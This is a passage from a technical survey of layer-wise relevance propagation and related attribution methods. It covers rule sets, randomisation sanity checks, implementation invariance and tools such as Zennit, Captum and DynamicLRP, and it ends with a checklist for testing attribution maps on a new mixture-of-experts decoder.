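Most practitioners no longer apply the z+ rule to every layer. Sixt and colleagues also tested the common combination of the epsilon rule for fully connected layers, here with $\varepsilon = 0$, and the alpha-beta rule for convolutional layers. They tried two settings of the alpha-beta rule, one of which is the z+ rule.

On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, randomizing the later parameters did change the maps, but only by making whole areas stronger or weaker. The fine detail inside those areas stayed the same. This is because the relevance vectors, by the cosine measure, remained distinct through the fully connected layers and began to converge as soon as they reached the convolutions. Sixt and Landgraf describe the result as a fixed map whose brightness the upper layers can adjust on a grid. For example, if the last convolution outputs 8×8 positions,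 the grid has 64 cells.

ResNet-50 benefits less from the mixed rule set. It has only one fully connected layer, and just before that layer the network averages each channel over all positions, so the backward pass assigns the same gradients to every position. The last convolutions work on a 7×7 grid, where a few successive 3×3 filters connect every position to every other. This makes the convergence global, and the mixed rule set didn't remove it.

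This rule set works on one architecture but fails on its successor, and faithfulness scores may not reveal the failure. In Pahde and colleagues' deletion test on ResNet-18, using the z+ rule throughout the network did almost as well as combining it with the epsilon rule, and Otsuki and colleagues' z+ maps for ResNet-50 outscored Grad-CAM. A method can do well on photographs with one object even if its maps are nearly the same for every class, because such images don't require a map to distinguish between classes.

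Other repairs use the difference between classes. Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one, and a contrastive version of Excitation Backprop introduces negative relevance at the final layer. Both make maps more sensitive to the class. Sixt and colleagues object that the layers below still converge, so adding more fully connected layers would bring the problem back. In the two-unit example, subtraction after five layers leaves (0.0024, −0.0024), and rescaling can make this small difference look as strong as any other map.

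The fault may be harmless for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features may be predictive by themselves and the image contains no competing evidence. The fault is serious for anyone who wants to know why a network preferred one class to another, or to explain a network after retraining only its last layers.

### What randomising the parameters can show

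Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, dispute the use of randomisation to rank methods. Several of them had developed LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their main objections don't depend on trusting LRP. They start with two kinds of test that gave conflicting results on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants score poorly under randomisation because their maps change little. But in a deletion test that replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred ones, the same methods clearly beat the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients.

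Their simplest explanation is that randomisation tests reward noise. For two maps $A$ and $B$, the SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If the maps have nothing to do with each other, the covariance is zero and the factor is small. A method that ignored the network and drew random pixels would therefore get an excellent score. Rank correlation has the same weakness, and so does the squared difference between normalised maps, which is 2 for unrelated maps with a mean of zero. The gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2. They may have responded to the new parameters, or their maps may have been noisy from the start, and the score can't separate the two.

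A second objection is that the procedure leaves part of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the output respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues illustrate this on VGG-16 by randomising everything above layer 12 and explaining the output with a mixture of the gamma and epsilon rules. The outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course remained visible, and uniform areas such as water and grass remained blank.

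Skip connections preserve even more of the signal when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34, the new scores for the 1,000 classes correlated strongly with the old ones, because the signal could bypass the randomised layer. The map barely changed either. They used LRP to separate the two paths and found that only the weaker part, which came through the random convolution, had changed much. A method whose map changed completely would have been wrong, even though it would have scored better on the randomisation test.

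They also argue statistically that, in ordinary ReLU networks, even random weights give large activations more influence than small ones. Suppose one group of inputs to a unit is ten times as strong as another group of the same size. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is at most about 3%. So a map can keep highlighting strongly activated regions for a good reason. The bound weakens when weak inputs greatly outnumber strong ones, but the probabilities estimated from the activations of three trained networks were low.

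Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation is useful for testing whether the parameters affect the map at all, but useless for ranking the methods that pass. This is persuasive for the methods with similarities between 0.4 and 0.8, but it doesn't answer the evidence against the z+ rule. Its similarities are very close to 1, which suggests that it fails even this basic test, and neither the comparison between a true and a random class nor the cosine measure involves a randomised network. The objections of 2022 and the findings of 2020 are therefore mostly compatible.

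A later result on the size of LRP scores is harder to interpret. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derive limits for a form of the alpha-beta rule in which negative contributions have weight $\beta$ and positive ones $1 + \beta$. If the output's relevance is 1, then after $n$ layers the sum of the positive scores exceeds the sum of the negative ones by at most

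$$2^{n-1}(1 + 2\beta)(1 + \beta)^{n-1} \quad \text{for } \beta > 0, \qquad \text{and by at most 1 for } \beta = 0.$$

These limits don't depend on the size of the network's weights, whereas the corresponding limit for the gradient includes the product of the weight norms of all layers. The 2025 paper presents this as the explanation for LRP's low sensitivity to randomisation. It can only be part of the explanation, because these tests usually rescale the maps before comparing them, which removes differences in size. The rank-one argument applies to the pattern that remains.

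The limit is also loose when $\beta$ is above zero. For $\beta = 1$ and 16 layers, it is about 3.2 billion. Each layer at most triples the sum of the absolute scores, which tightens the limit to about 43 million, but conservation would still allow very large positive and negative scores that cancel.

In the paper's experiments, LRP maps averaged over altered copies of an image stabilized faster than gradient maps. On ResNet-50, with 25 copies and maps rescaled to equal length, two separate gradient averages were about 2.2 times as far apart as two z+ averages. The gradient was about as stable as LRP with $\beta = 1$. The z+ rule loses the most information about the later layers but gave the most stable maps, so stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness.

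### One function, two networks

Implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same map, approaches the problem from another side. According to You and colleagues, Sundararajan and colleagues showed in 2017 that LRP violates it, using two networks that differ only in how they arrange their ReLUs. A pair of this kind is easy to construct:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

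The only difference is whether the network subtracts 1 before or after the first ReLU. If $x_1$ is below 1, both outputs are zero, and otherwise the two expressions are identical. For $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both give 1. The maps depend on what the rule does with the constant:

| | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule (ε = 0), constant keeps its share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Same rule, all relevance goes to the inputs | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
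| Leave-one-out | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

When the constant's share of the relevance is left with the constant, the rule equals Gradient × Input and the maps agree, but the input scores add up to 2 instead of 1. Conserving relevance on the inputs requires reassigning that share to them. In $f$, the constant belongs to the final unit, so its share is divided between both inputs, whereas in $g$ it belongs to the first hidden unit, so its share goes only to $x_1$. In this example, the map depends on the arrangement because the inputs must conserve relevance.

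One can object that a method meant to describe a network's inner workings shouldn't have to be invariant to implementation. Scores for internal units have to depend on the implementation because the units differ between implementations, and LRP's users study such units.

The objection is weaker for scores on the inputs. In the example, $x_2$ passes through the same ReLU, with the same value and the same connection to the final unit, in both networks, but its score doubles from −0.5 to −1. If the map described the mechanism, changing how the network treats $x_1$ shouldn't alter the score of an unchanged path. Nor should merging batch normalisation or regrouping a product of three factors change the map, because engineers make such choices for convenience or speed.

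A fairer requirement would be that two maps differ only when there is an identifiable difference in mechanism. This is harder to test, since people may disagree about which rewritings leave the mechanism unchanged. Strict invariance is clearly defined, but passing it proves little. The first-pixel rule passes because its map depends only on the output value.

### How free is the reference point?

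Deep Taylor decomposition was meant to give the rules a firmer theoretical basis by deriving them from a choice of root point, the reference input at which a unit's relevance is zero. Montavon and colleagues call this choice the one free variable of a Taylor decomposition. Sixt and Landgraf argue that the choice is so unconstrained that the theory can justify almost any map.

The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ from the small network has the input (2, 1) and a relevance of 2. The z+ rule's shares of (2, 0) come from the root (1, 1). The root (2, 2) is also non-negative and equally far from the input, but it gives (0, 2), so all the relevance goes to $x_2$, the input that lowers the unit's activation. The epsilon rule's shares of (4, −2) come from the origin, but the root (3, 3) is equally far from the input and gives (−2, 4). Choosing (1, 1) over (2, 2), or the origin over (3, 3), therefore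 requires a criterion other than distance or the permitted range of inputs.

Sixt and Landgraf then examine decomposition through several layers. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. The first-order expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same region as the input, and in deep networks these regions can be tiny. Expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge them. This weakens one argument for deep decomposition, that it avoids root points people can't distinguish from the original image.

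If the roots stay fixed for small changes in the input, the whole procedure collapses into a familiar formula:

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}).$$

This is the gradient times the distance from the root. When the root is at zero and has no relevance, it equals Gradient × Input, so the method would return the noisy gradient it was designed to improve on. If the roots move with the input, the derivative of the root's position enters the relevance of the layer below. The theory barely limits that derivative, so a suitable choice of moving roots can produce any desired map.

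The standard rules avoid calculating roots by assuming that a unit's relevance is its activation times a constant. Sixt and Landgraf calculated the roots this implies for 1,000 random inputs to a three-layer network with ten units per layer. For each of four rules, including the z+ rule and the gamma rule, some roots had a different gradient from the input and therefore lay in another region. Some roots also had exactly the same network output as the input, so the distance between the two points explained nothing about the output. These counterexamples refute a general guarantee, but because the network was untrained, they don't show how large the resulting errors are in a trained classifier.

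Smooth activation functions remove the boundaries between regions, but each further layer of the decomposition then brings in a higher derivative, up to order $n$ for $n$ layers, and nobody knows how such chains behave.

The critique removes a reason for trusting the rules without proving that their maps are wrong. It also applies to the newer rules for transformers, since Achtibat and colleagues used the same framework to justify their treatment of normalisation. Deep Taylor decomposition has no uniqueness result like the one for Shapley values, which are the only scores that satisfy a set of four stated requirements. Deriving a rule from it shows that the rule is one of many possible ones, so the case for using that rule on a particular network has to come from experiments.

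## Can one rule set be made to cover any network?

Testing a rule on a network requires software that applies it at every step of the calculation. Most such software attaches rules to modules. In PyTorch, a library researchers use to build many of these networks, a module is a named component such as a linear layer or a convolution. The software can fail even when a suitable rule exists, because some steps have no module of their own. For example, programmers usually write a skip connection as a plain plus sign, and may write the matrix products in attention directly into the code.

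### Rules attached to modules

Zennit is a widely used PyTorch library for LRP. According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, a rule overwrites the gradient of one module, and a composite maps rules to modules. A composite is therefore a rule set written as code. It might assign the epsilon rule to fully connected layers and the z+ rule to convolutions. Canonisers first rewrite parts of the network to suit the rules, for example by merging batch normalisation into a convolution.

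To overwrite a gradient, Zennit uses hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls when a module runs. The hooks make the backward pass carry relevance instead of gradients. Between modules there is no hook, so PyTorch applies the ordinary chain rule to whatever arrives, even though it is now relevance. Suppose a relevance of 6 reaches a step without a hook:

| Step | Relevance of first input | Relevance of second input | Sum |
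|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Product, 3 × 2 = 6 | 12 | 18 | 30 |

The gradient of an addition is 1 for each input, so both inputs receive the full 6. In a product, the gradient for each factor is the other factor, which multiplies the total by 3 + 2 = 5. The product would conserve the total only if its two factors happened to add up to 1.

The usual remedy is to wrap such a step in its own module and give that module a rule, but someone has to find these steps in every new architecture. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias point out that this work never ends, since there can always be more module types, and that much of it is repetitive because different modules contain the same elementary operations.

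LXT, the software for AttnLRP, also replaces functions. Its drop-in replacements give the same results as PyTorch's functions in the forward pass but compute LRP in the backward pass. They can reach steps outside modules, but someone has to edit each model's code to use them. Lee and colleagues list the supported models as Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, and note that each needs its own modified copy. Rules that work on an architecture are of little use to someone whose software doesn't support it, and T5 is missing from the list even though Achtibat and colleagues had tested AttnLRP on Flan-T5-XL in 2024.

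### What the tools do with an unknown layer

Before computing anything, the LRP code in Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, checks every module that contains no other modules. It stops with an error if a module has neither a rule from the user nor a default. The defaults apply the epsilon rule to linear layers, two-dimensional convolutions and batch normalisation, several pooling layers and a special addition module. ReLU, hyperbolic tangent and dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) need no rule. Layer normalisation and softmax have no default, so a transformer that uses them as modules fails the check unless the user supplies rules for them.

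Raising an error is better than returning a wrong map, but this check only covers modules. Every module in the standard ResNet-50 is supported, so the network passes even if its 16 skip connections are written as plain plus signs. Each addition then sends the full relevance down both paths. Captum can reveal the problem by returning the difference between the output and the sum of the scores, but only if the user asks for it. According to the documentation of the LRP function, the scores add up to one, but the code multiplies them by the output before returning them.

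A user can remove the error by adding the layer type to the list. This is reasonable for three-dimensional convolutions, because a convolution is a weighted sum in any number of dimensions. Adding layer normalisation to the list would also remove the error, but the epsilon rule would still be unsuitable for it.

Captum's DeepLIFT documentation, *deep lift*, warns that the method supports only some activation functions and can't access the inside of PyTorch's built-in LSTM. Captum's *FAQ* adds that DeepLIFT doesn't work properly if a programmer calls an activation function directly instead of through a module, or reuses a module. This advice is partly out of date, because Captum's source code now includes DeepLIFT rules for individual operations such as exponentials, divisions and matrix products. A comment in the code explains that module hooks miss direct calls. Other comments warn that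 the plain gradient, which these rules replace, can give scores that don't sum to the correct total.

For a product $uv$ with baseline values $u_0$ and $v_0$, the new rule gives $u$ the score

$$(u - u_0)\,\frac{v + v_0}{2},$$

and $v$ the corresponding score. If $u = 3$, $v = 2$ and both baselines are 0, each factor gets 3, the same as under AttnLRP's equal division. If both baselines are 1, the scores are 3 and 2, which add up to the change in the product from 1 to 6. Equal division is therefore not neutral, because it matches a baseline of zero and other baselines give different shares.

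DeepExplainer, a related tool in the SHAP library, uses background examples supplied by the user, according to SHAP's documentation. It may do no more than print a warning for an unrecognized layer. In *Problem with Shap Deep Explainer in fastai model*, a user's log contains the same warning for a flattening layer and a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest of several numbers. If DeepExplainer then uses the ordinary gradient, the flattening layer does no harm because it only rearranges numbers. Max-pooling is riskier because the largest number may be in one place for the actual input and in another for the background example.

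The tool can also fail on a network whose layers all have rules. *Backward hook with shap.DeepExplainer on simple models with PyTorch* reports that DeepExplainer stopped with an error on a standard ResNet-50 because of an in-place operation, which overwrites its input to save memory. The user recalled that the same problem had once caused only a warning.

### Rules attached to operations

DynamicLRP, a method by Lee and colleagues, applies its rules to elementary operations instead of modules. During the forward pass, PyTorch records every such operation in a computation graph, which it later uses to calculate gradients. The graph records an addition the same way whether it comes from a plus sign in the code or from inside a module. New architectures mostly rearrange familiar operations, so one can write a rule for each operation once and use it in all of them. DynamicLRP has rules for 47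 operations.

The main difficulty is that PyTorch keeps only the numbers it needs for gradients. The gradient of an addition is always 1, so PyTorch discards the two inputs, but DynamicLRP needs them to divide the relevance of $c = a + b$:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|}\,R_c, \qquad R_b = \frac{|b|}{|a| + |b|}\,R_c.$$

DynamicLRP therefore postpones the division until it has recovered the inputs. Lee and colleagues call the record of a postponed division a promise. Suppose an addition has a relevance of 4, and its inputs were 6 and 2. The 6 came from a ReLU followed by a reshaping step:

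1. DynamicLRP creates a promise that holds the relevance of 4, with one branch for each missing input.
2. The first branch reaches the reshaping step, which stored no values. It records how to repeat this step forward and how to pass relevance back through it.
3. The branch then reaches the ReLU, whose output PyTorch did store. DynamicLRP repeats the reshaping on this output and recovers the 6.
4. The ReLU waits while the second branch recovers the 2 in the same way.
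5. DynamicLRP now divides the relevance into 3 and 1. The 3 goes back through the recorded reshaping step to the ReLU, and normal propagation resumes.

Skip connections can block this procedure. DynamicLRP normally processes an operation only after receiving all the relevance from later operations, so in a residual block, the operation where the two paths separate has to wait for relevance from both. If one branch needs a value stored at that operation, it can't divide its relevance and pass it back until it gets the value, but the operation can't be processed until that relevance arrives. DynamicLRP breaks this deadlock by letting the branch fetch the value early, while still waiting for relevance from both paths before passing it on.

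Recovering lost values takes memory and some time. Sums, means and concatenations also need promises, and they make up 224 of the 779 operations in the vision transformer ViT-B-16. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP produced 21.8 explanations per second and used 2.3 GB of memory, compared with 29.4 per second and 1.4 GB for Zennit. On ViT-B-16, it was faster than AttnLRP, at 9.7 per second compared with 6.0, but used more memory, at 1.6 GB compared with 0.96 GB.

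### What full coverage leaves open

Lee and colleagues counted the operations in 15 models for images, speech and text, including ResNet-50, Llama 3.2 1B and Mamba-130M. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, DynamicLRP has a rule for 31,464 of 31,465. The exception is a weight-normalisation step in the speech model Wav2Vec2. (The figures for the individual models add up to only 30,865, but this hardly affects the percentage.)

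None of the 15 networks is an LSTM, a mixture of experts or a graph network. The published list of 47 operations includes neither the sigmoid nor the hyperbolic tangent, both of which a standard LSTM uses at every time step.

A rule set can also cover every operation in a network and still apply the wrong rule to some of them, because the right rule can depend on an operation's purpose, which can't be determined from its type. A multiplication, for example, may be an LSTM gate, the gate in a Llama feed-forward layer or the last step of a normalisation. Dividing relevance equally between the two factors worked well for Llama's gates but barely beat a random order in an LSTM for film reviews. Neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP divides it equally in normalisation.

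The normalisation in Llama, which divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared value, shows what can go wrong. For the vector (3, 1), the squares are 9 and 1, their mean is 5, and the layer multiplies both features by $1/\sqrt{5}$. Suppose the second output feature has a relevance of 1 and the first has none. AttnLRP's rule for the whole layer returns this relevance unchanged. Suppose we instead use separate rules for the elementary operations: equal division for products, proportional division for means, and no change for functions with one input. The second feature then gets 0.5 directly, and the other 0.5 goes through the multiplier to the squares, in the ratio 9 to 1.

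| Rules applied to | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole normalisation layer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Its elementary operations | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |

Both versions conserve relevance, but the second gives 0.45 to a feature whose only effect on this output was to reduce it. This example doesn't use DynamicLRP's own rules, but the same problem arises there. DynamicLRP's list includes layer normalisation as a single operation and also the elementary operations a programmer can build it from. Lee and colleagues don't test whether both forms give the same map.

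DynamicLRP's rule for addition also assumes a particular purpose for the attribution. It divides relevance among the inputs by their absolute size, so it hides which inputs lowered the sum. Otsuki and colleagues divided relevance this way at ResNet's skip connections, and DynamicLRP does so for additions in general.

### How faithful are the maps?

Lee and colleagues measured faithfulness on six of their models. They used the area between the two deletion curves for the image and text classifiers and for next-word prediction. For question answering, they measured how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer. Higher scores are better on both measures. The specialised software is Zennit for VGG-16 and AttnLRP for the other models.

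| Model and task | Integrated Gradients | Specialised software | DynamicLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNette | 1.39 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| ViT-B-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, film reviews | 1.77 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wikipedia | 1.68 | 3.16 | 2.59 |
| BERT, questions | 0.438 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| RoBERTa-large, questions | 0.353 | – | 0.937 |
| Flan-T5-large, questions | 0.798 | – | 0.951 |

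The tie on the vision transformer is the most encouraging result, because DynamicLRP achieved it without a modified copy of the model. Its lead on VGG-16 is small and depends on which pixels are removed first. Removing the most relevant pixels first did slightly more damage with Zennit's ranking (2.72 against 2.65). DynamicLRP was ahead overall only because it better identified the pixels that had little effect on VGG-16's output.

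On Llama, DynamicLRP scored 15% and 18% below AttnLRP. Lee and colleagues suggest that DynamicLRP spreads relevance more evenly over equally influential tokens, while AttnLRP produces sharper peaks that suit ranking-based tests. This explanation is weak because a ranking doesn't depend on how sharp the peaks are, so DynamicLRP must have put some tokens in a less useful order. The cause could be the rule for addition or the gamma rule, but Lee and colleagues tested neither possibility. They used the gamma rule here with $\gamma = 1$, although Achtibat and colleagues had found that language models didn't need it.

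The scores for question answering are high, but the test is easy. Lee and colleagues removed the question's tokens from the ranking before looking for the most relevant one. BERT and RoBERTa also use each token's own vector to predict whether that token starts or ends the answer, so a method can pick the right token just by sending enough relevance along the skip connections. For RoBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large, there was no other version of LRP to compare with.

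DynamicLRP doesn't remove the need for tuning either. For question answering, Lee and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.001, a thousandth of the value they used for the other text tasks. They don't report how they chose the two values.

They also give no faithfulness score for Mamba-130M, although DynamicLRP covers all 3,421 of its operations. That score would be a valuable test because attribution in this architecture depends heavily on how products are treated. In Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' experiments on an image version of Mamba, the faithfulness score fell almost to zero without the special treatment of the state-space layer. A general rule for multiplication might score well on Mamba, but covering every product doesn't make that likely.

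### Attribution as a game

Another way to cover many networks is to derive the rules from a single principle. *Playing the Network Backward* does this with a two-player game, building on a 2025 result by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos about ReLU networks. The players start at the output and move backward through the network one unit at a time. At each unit, the player whose turn it is can stop and receive nothing, or continue and receive the expected value of the rest of the game. A sensible player continues only if that value is positive, just as a ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

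In the first version, the Stopping Game, the next unit is chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to the absolute values of the weights. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. In the small network with output $h_1 + 2h_2$, where $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, four routes lead to the inputs. Multiplying each route's probability by the weight totals along that route, here 3 × 2 = 6, undoes the division that turned weights into probabilities.

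| Route from the output | Probability | Probability × 6 | Whose turn at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$, then $x_1$ | 1/6 | 1 | First player |
| $h_1$, then $x_2$ | 1/6 | 1 | First player |
| $h_2$, then $x_1$ | 1/3 | 2 | First player |
| $h_2$, then $x_2$ | 1/3 | 2 | Opponent |

Subtracting the opponent's total from the first player's gives the gradient, which is 3 for $x_1$ and 1 − 2 = −1 for $x_2$. The game also shows the two effects of $x_2$ separately, whereas the gradient shows only their difference.

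In the second version, the Routing Game, the players choose the next unit themselves. They can't always pick the best one, because the game rewards them for spreading their choices. If $c_i$ is the size of unit $i$'s contribution, counting positive and negative contributions separately, the probability of moving to unit $i$ is

$$\pi_i = \frac{c_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_k c_k^{1/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how widely the choices spread. At $\tau = 1$, the probabilities are proportional to the contributions, and the game reproduces the alpha-beta rule with any weights, including the z+ rule. Deep Taylor decomposition had provided a derivation only for the z+ rule. Lower temperatures favour the largest contribution. Contributions of 2 and 1 have probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 at $\tau = 1$, but 0.85 and 0.15 at $\tau = 0.4$.

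The framework's exact results are limited to the gradient and the alpha-beta family on ReLU networks. For transformers, it holds the attention weights, normalisation statistics and activation gates fixed, so it doesn't derive AttnLRP's rules for softmax and products. It also doesn't identify one correct rule. The paper acknowledges that a network's architecture does not determine which game to use, much as Deep Taylor decomposition leaves the choice of reference point open.

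The game does suggest new settings, which the paper tested on ViT-B/16 with 565 ImageNet photographs. The settings came from a search on 50 other images, and the competing methods could be tuned in the same way. The table shows the version of each method that best located the object. The deletion test covers the first 20% of removed pixels, and lower scores are better. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly.

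| Method | Relevance on the object (higher is better) | Deletion test (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| LRP with the gamma rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Routing Game, τ = 1 (alpha-beta rule) | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Routing Game, tuned | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

The tuned game puts the most relevance on the object, and it kept this advantage on another photograph dataset, Pascal VOC, where it scored 0.459 with unchanged settings. The best competing method scored 0.413 after fresh tuning. But the tuned version is less faithful and less stable than the alpha-beta rule it started from. Tuning for faithfulness instead improves the deletion score to 6.78, which is still worse than AttnLRP's. A lower temperature concentrates relevance on a few patches of the object, and this can remove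 evidence that the network took from the background.

The framework also lets researchers compare the routes themselves instead of the finished maps. When the researchers randomised the parameters of ViT-B/16, the new routes differed from the original ones about as much as the routes of two random networks differ from each other. Yet the maps from the alpha-beta version kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original maps, the highest of any method tested. The backward calculation had changed almost completely, but adding up the routes at each pixel hid much of that change in the maps.

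## How can one tell whether a map is trustworthy on a new network, and what can replace it?

Attribution software can produce a map for a new network even if its rules don't suit that network, so the map has to be tested there. A hypothetical 24-layer decoder, a transformer that predicts each token from the ones before it, can show how. Each layer has an attention block and a mixture-of-experts block whose router keeps two experts per token. Each expert is a gated feed-forward layer. Every block has a skip connection around it and RMS normalisation before it, as in Llama.

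Suppose the model answered a 500-token prompt with "yes" rather than "no". The output to explain is the difference between its scores for those two words. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most computation, and it is best to fix any failure before running the next check.

### List every operation and its rule

The list should come from PyTorch's computation graph, because a list of modules would be incomplete.

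| Operation | Rule to start with | Alternative to test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers | Epsilon rule, ε = 0 | Gamma rule |
| Skip connections | Division in proportion to signed contributions | Division by absolute size |
| RMS normalisation | Multiplier detached | – |
| Products in attention | Equal division | Attention weights detached |
| Softmax in attention | AttnLRP's first-order rule | No relevance |
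| Rotary position encoding | Fixed rotation, treated as a linear layer | Separate share for positions |
| SiLU | Sigmoid detached | – |
| Gate times signal in an expert | Equal division | Gate detached |
| Router weight times expert output | Router weight detached | Equal division |
| Choice of experts | None | Separate explanation of the router |

Running Gradient × Input on modified code handles linear layers and skip connections automatically, so only the products, normalisation and activation functions need changes.

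An operation with no rule in the list is a bad result. The likely gaps in this model are the router's product and fused attention, which computes attention in a single function and so hides the softmax from the software. A listed rule can also be coded incorrectly, so it helps to test each one on a tiny example with a known answer. For instance, a rule that divides a product equally between its two factors must return 3 and 3 for 3 × 2 = 6.

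### Follow the totals

The next check adds up the relevance above and below each block. The two totals can differ for legitimate reasons, because biases keep some relevance and so does softmax under AttnLRP. What matters is the remainder:

$$\text{unexplained} = R_{\text{above}} - R_{\text{below}} - R_{\text{biases}} - R_{\text{softmax}}.$$

It should be zero apart from rounding errors. The sum of the absolute scores is also worth recording, because large positive and negative scores can cancel in the total.

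| Bad result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The total doubles at every skip connection | An ordinary gradient copies relevance onto both paths |
| The total drops to almost zero below a normalisation layer | The multiplier is not detached |
| Relevance that passes through the experts roughly doubles | Both factors of the gate receive the full amount |
| The total holds, but the absolute scores grow many times larger | Contributions nearly cancel at an addition |
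| A similar share disappears in every linear layer | The stabiliser is too large |

With 48 skip connections, the mistake in the first row would multiply the total by about 280 trillion. The other faults can be much smaller, so one should check each block instead of only comparing the input scores with the output.

### Rewrite part of the network

A map shouldn't change when a programmer writes the same calculation differently. To test this, one can rewrite part of the model's code, confirm that the output stays the same, and compare the maps. Rounding alone changes a map slightly, so running the model at a different numerical precision shows how much change to ignore.

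Different rewrites expose different faults. Multiplying an expert's signal weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 does not change the model's output. If the map changes anyway, the stabiliser is probably too large for the activations. Adding two identical hidden units whose output weights cancel exposes rules that favour positive contributions.

The router allows a rewrite that matters more for this model. An expert's last layer is linear, so the code can apply the router weight to the expert's output or, earlier, to its signal or gate. Suppose the router weight is 0.5, the gate's activation is 4 and the signal is 3, so the product is 6. Equal division then gives:

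| Where the code applies the router weight | Router weight | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the expert's output | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| To the signal | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| To the gate | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Different words of the prompt may supply these three factors, so the map can depend on where the programmer chose to multiply. Detaching the router weight assigns relevance of 3 each to the gate and the signal in every version, so the list starts with this rule, even though equal division scored higher on Mixtral. Dividing the relevance among all three factors in one step would also remove this dependence, but someone would have to identify the factors in the code.

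Users of LRP also have to run this check for each rule set, because some rules are not implementation invariant. Sarpong and Commey state that LRP is implementation invariant for the standard rules on specific families of architectures, and an appendix adds the condition that the network has no biases. This is true of the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ on ReLU networks without biases, where it equals Gradient × Input, but not of the gamma rule, which they list among the most common rules. In the small two-input network, which has no biases, adding two cancelling ReLU units changes the gamma map with $\gamma = 1$ from (4.67, 0.33) to (4.24, 0.76). The z+ map changes too, and You and colleagues' three-factor product is a published counterexample for AttnLRP.

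### Randomise the weights

This check replaces the trained weights in the upper half of the model with random ones and recomputes the map. Skip connections can carry much of the signal past the random layers, so one should first confirm that the model's preference for "yes" over "no" has changed. If one randomises individual experts, they must be ones the router selects for this prompt, because the others contribute nothing to the output.

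It is a bad result if the map barely changes when the output changes greatly. This suggests that a rule with only positive shares has erased the information from the upper layers, or that the software is still using stored values from the original model. A complete change in the map is only weak evidence that the map is trustworthy, since Binder and colleagues showed that these tests give noisy maps better scores.

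### Remove tokens in more than one way

The perturbation test measures the area between the two deletion curves. It should use at least two kinds of replacement for the deleted words, such as a neutral placeholder and random words from other prompts. If one rule set scores higher with placeholders and another with random words, the scores probably depend on how the model responds to unnatural text, and neither result is a good basis for choosing between the rule sets.

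This model also requires two test runs for each replacement, one with the router free to choose new experts and one with the original experts fixed. If the map does well with fixed experts but badly with free ones, the likely cause is the missing rule for the choice of experts. If it does badly both times, the problem is elsewhere, and swapping one rule at a time for its alternative in the list can help find it.

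Retraining avoids some of the trouble with unnatural inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe a test by Hooker and colleagues that removes the top-ranked features from the training data, trains a new model and measures how far accuracy drops. Retraining a large decoder for every map is unrealistic. A less demanding test, by Bastings and colleagues, inserts a known shortcut into the training data, such as a word that gives away the answer. The tester confirms that the trained model uses the shortcut and then checks whether the map ranks it near the top. Fine-tuning a copy of the decoder would be enough, although success with one obvious shortcut doesn't guarantee success with subtler evidence.

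Leave-one-out is the last check. Removing every token of the prompt takes 500 additional runs, so one might sample 30 tokens from each of 20 prompts, for a total of 600. Individual disagreements are more informative than the overall correlation:

| Relevance | Effect of removal | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Large | The token acts through attention weights, a gate or the choice of experts |
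| Large | Near zero | Other tokens carry the same evidence |
| Positive | Raises the output | A rule hides negative contributions, or the token takes attention from a more useful one |

The result in the second row may not be a fault in the map. The map is right to give relevance to several similar tokens if removing them together has a large effect, and is probably wrong otherwise.

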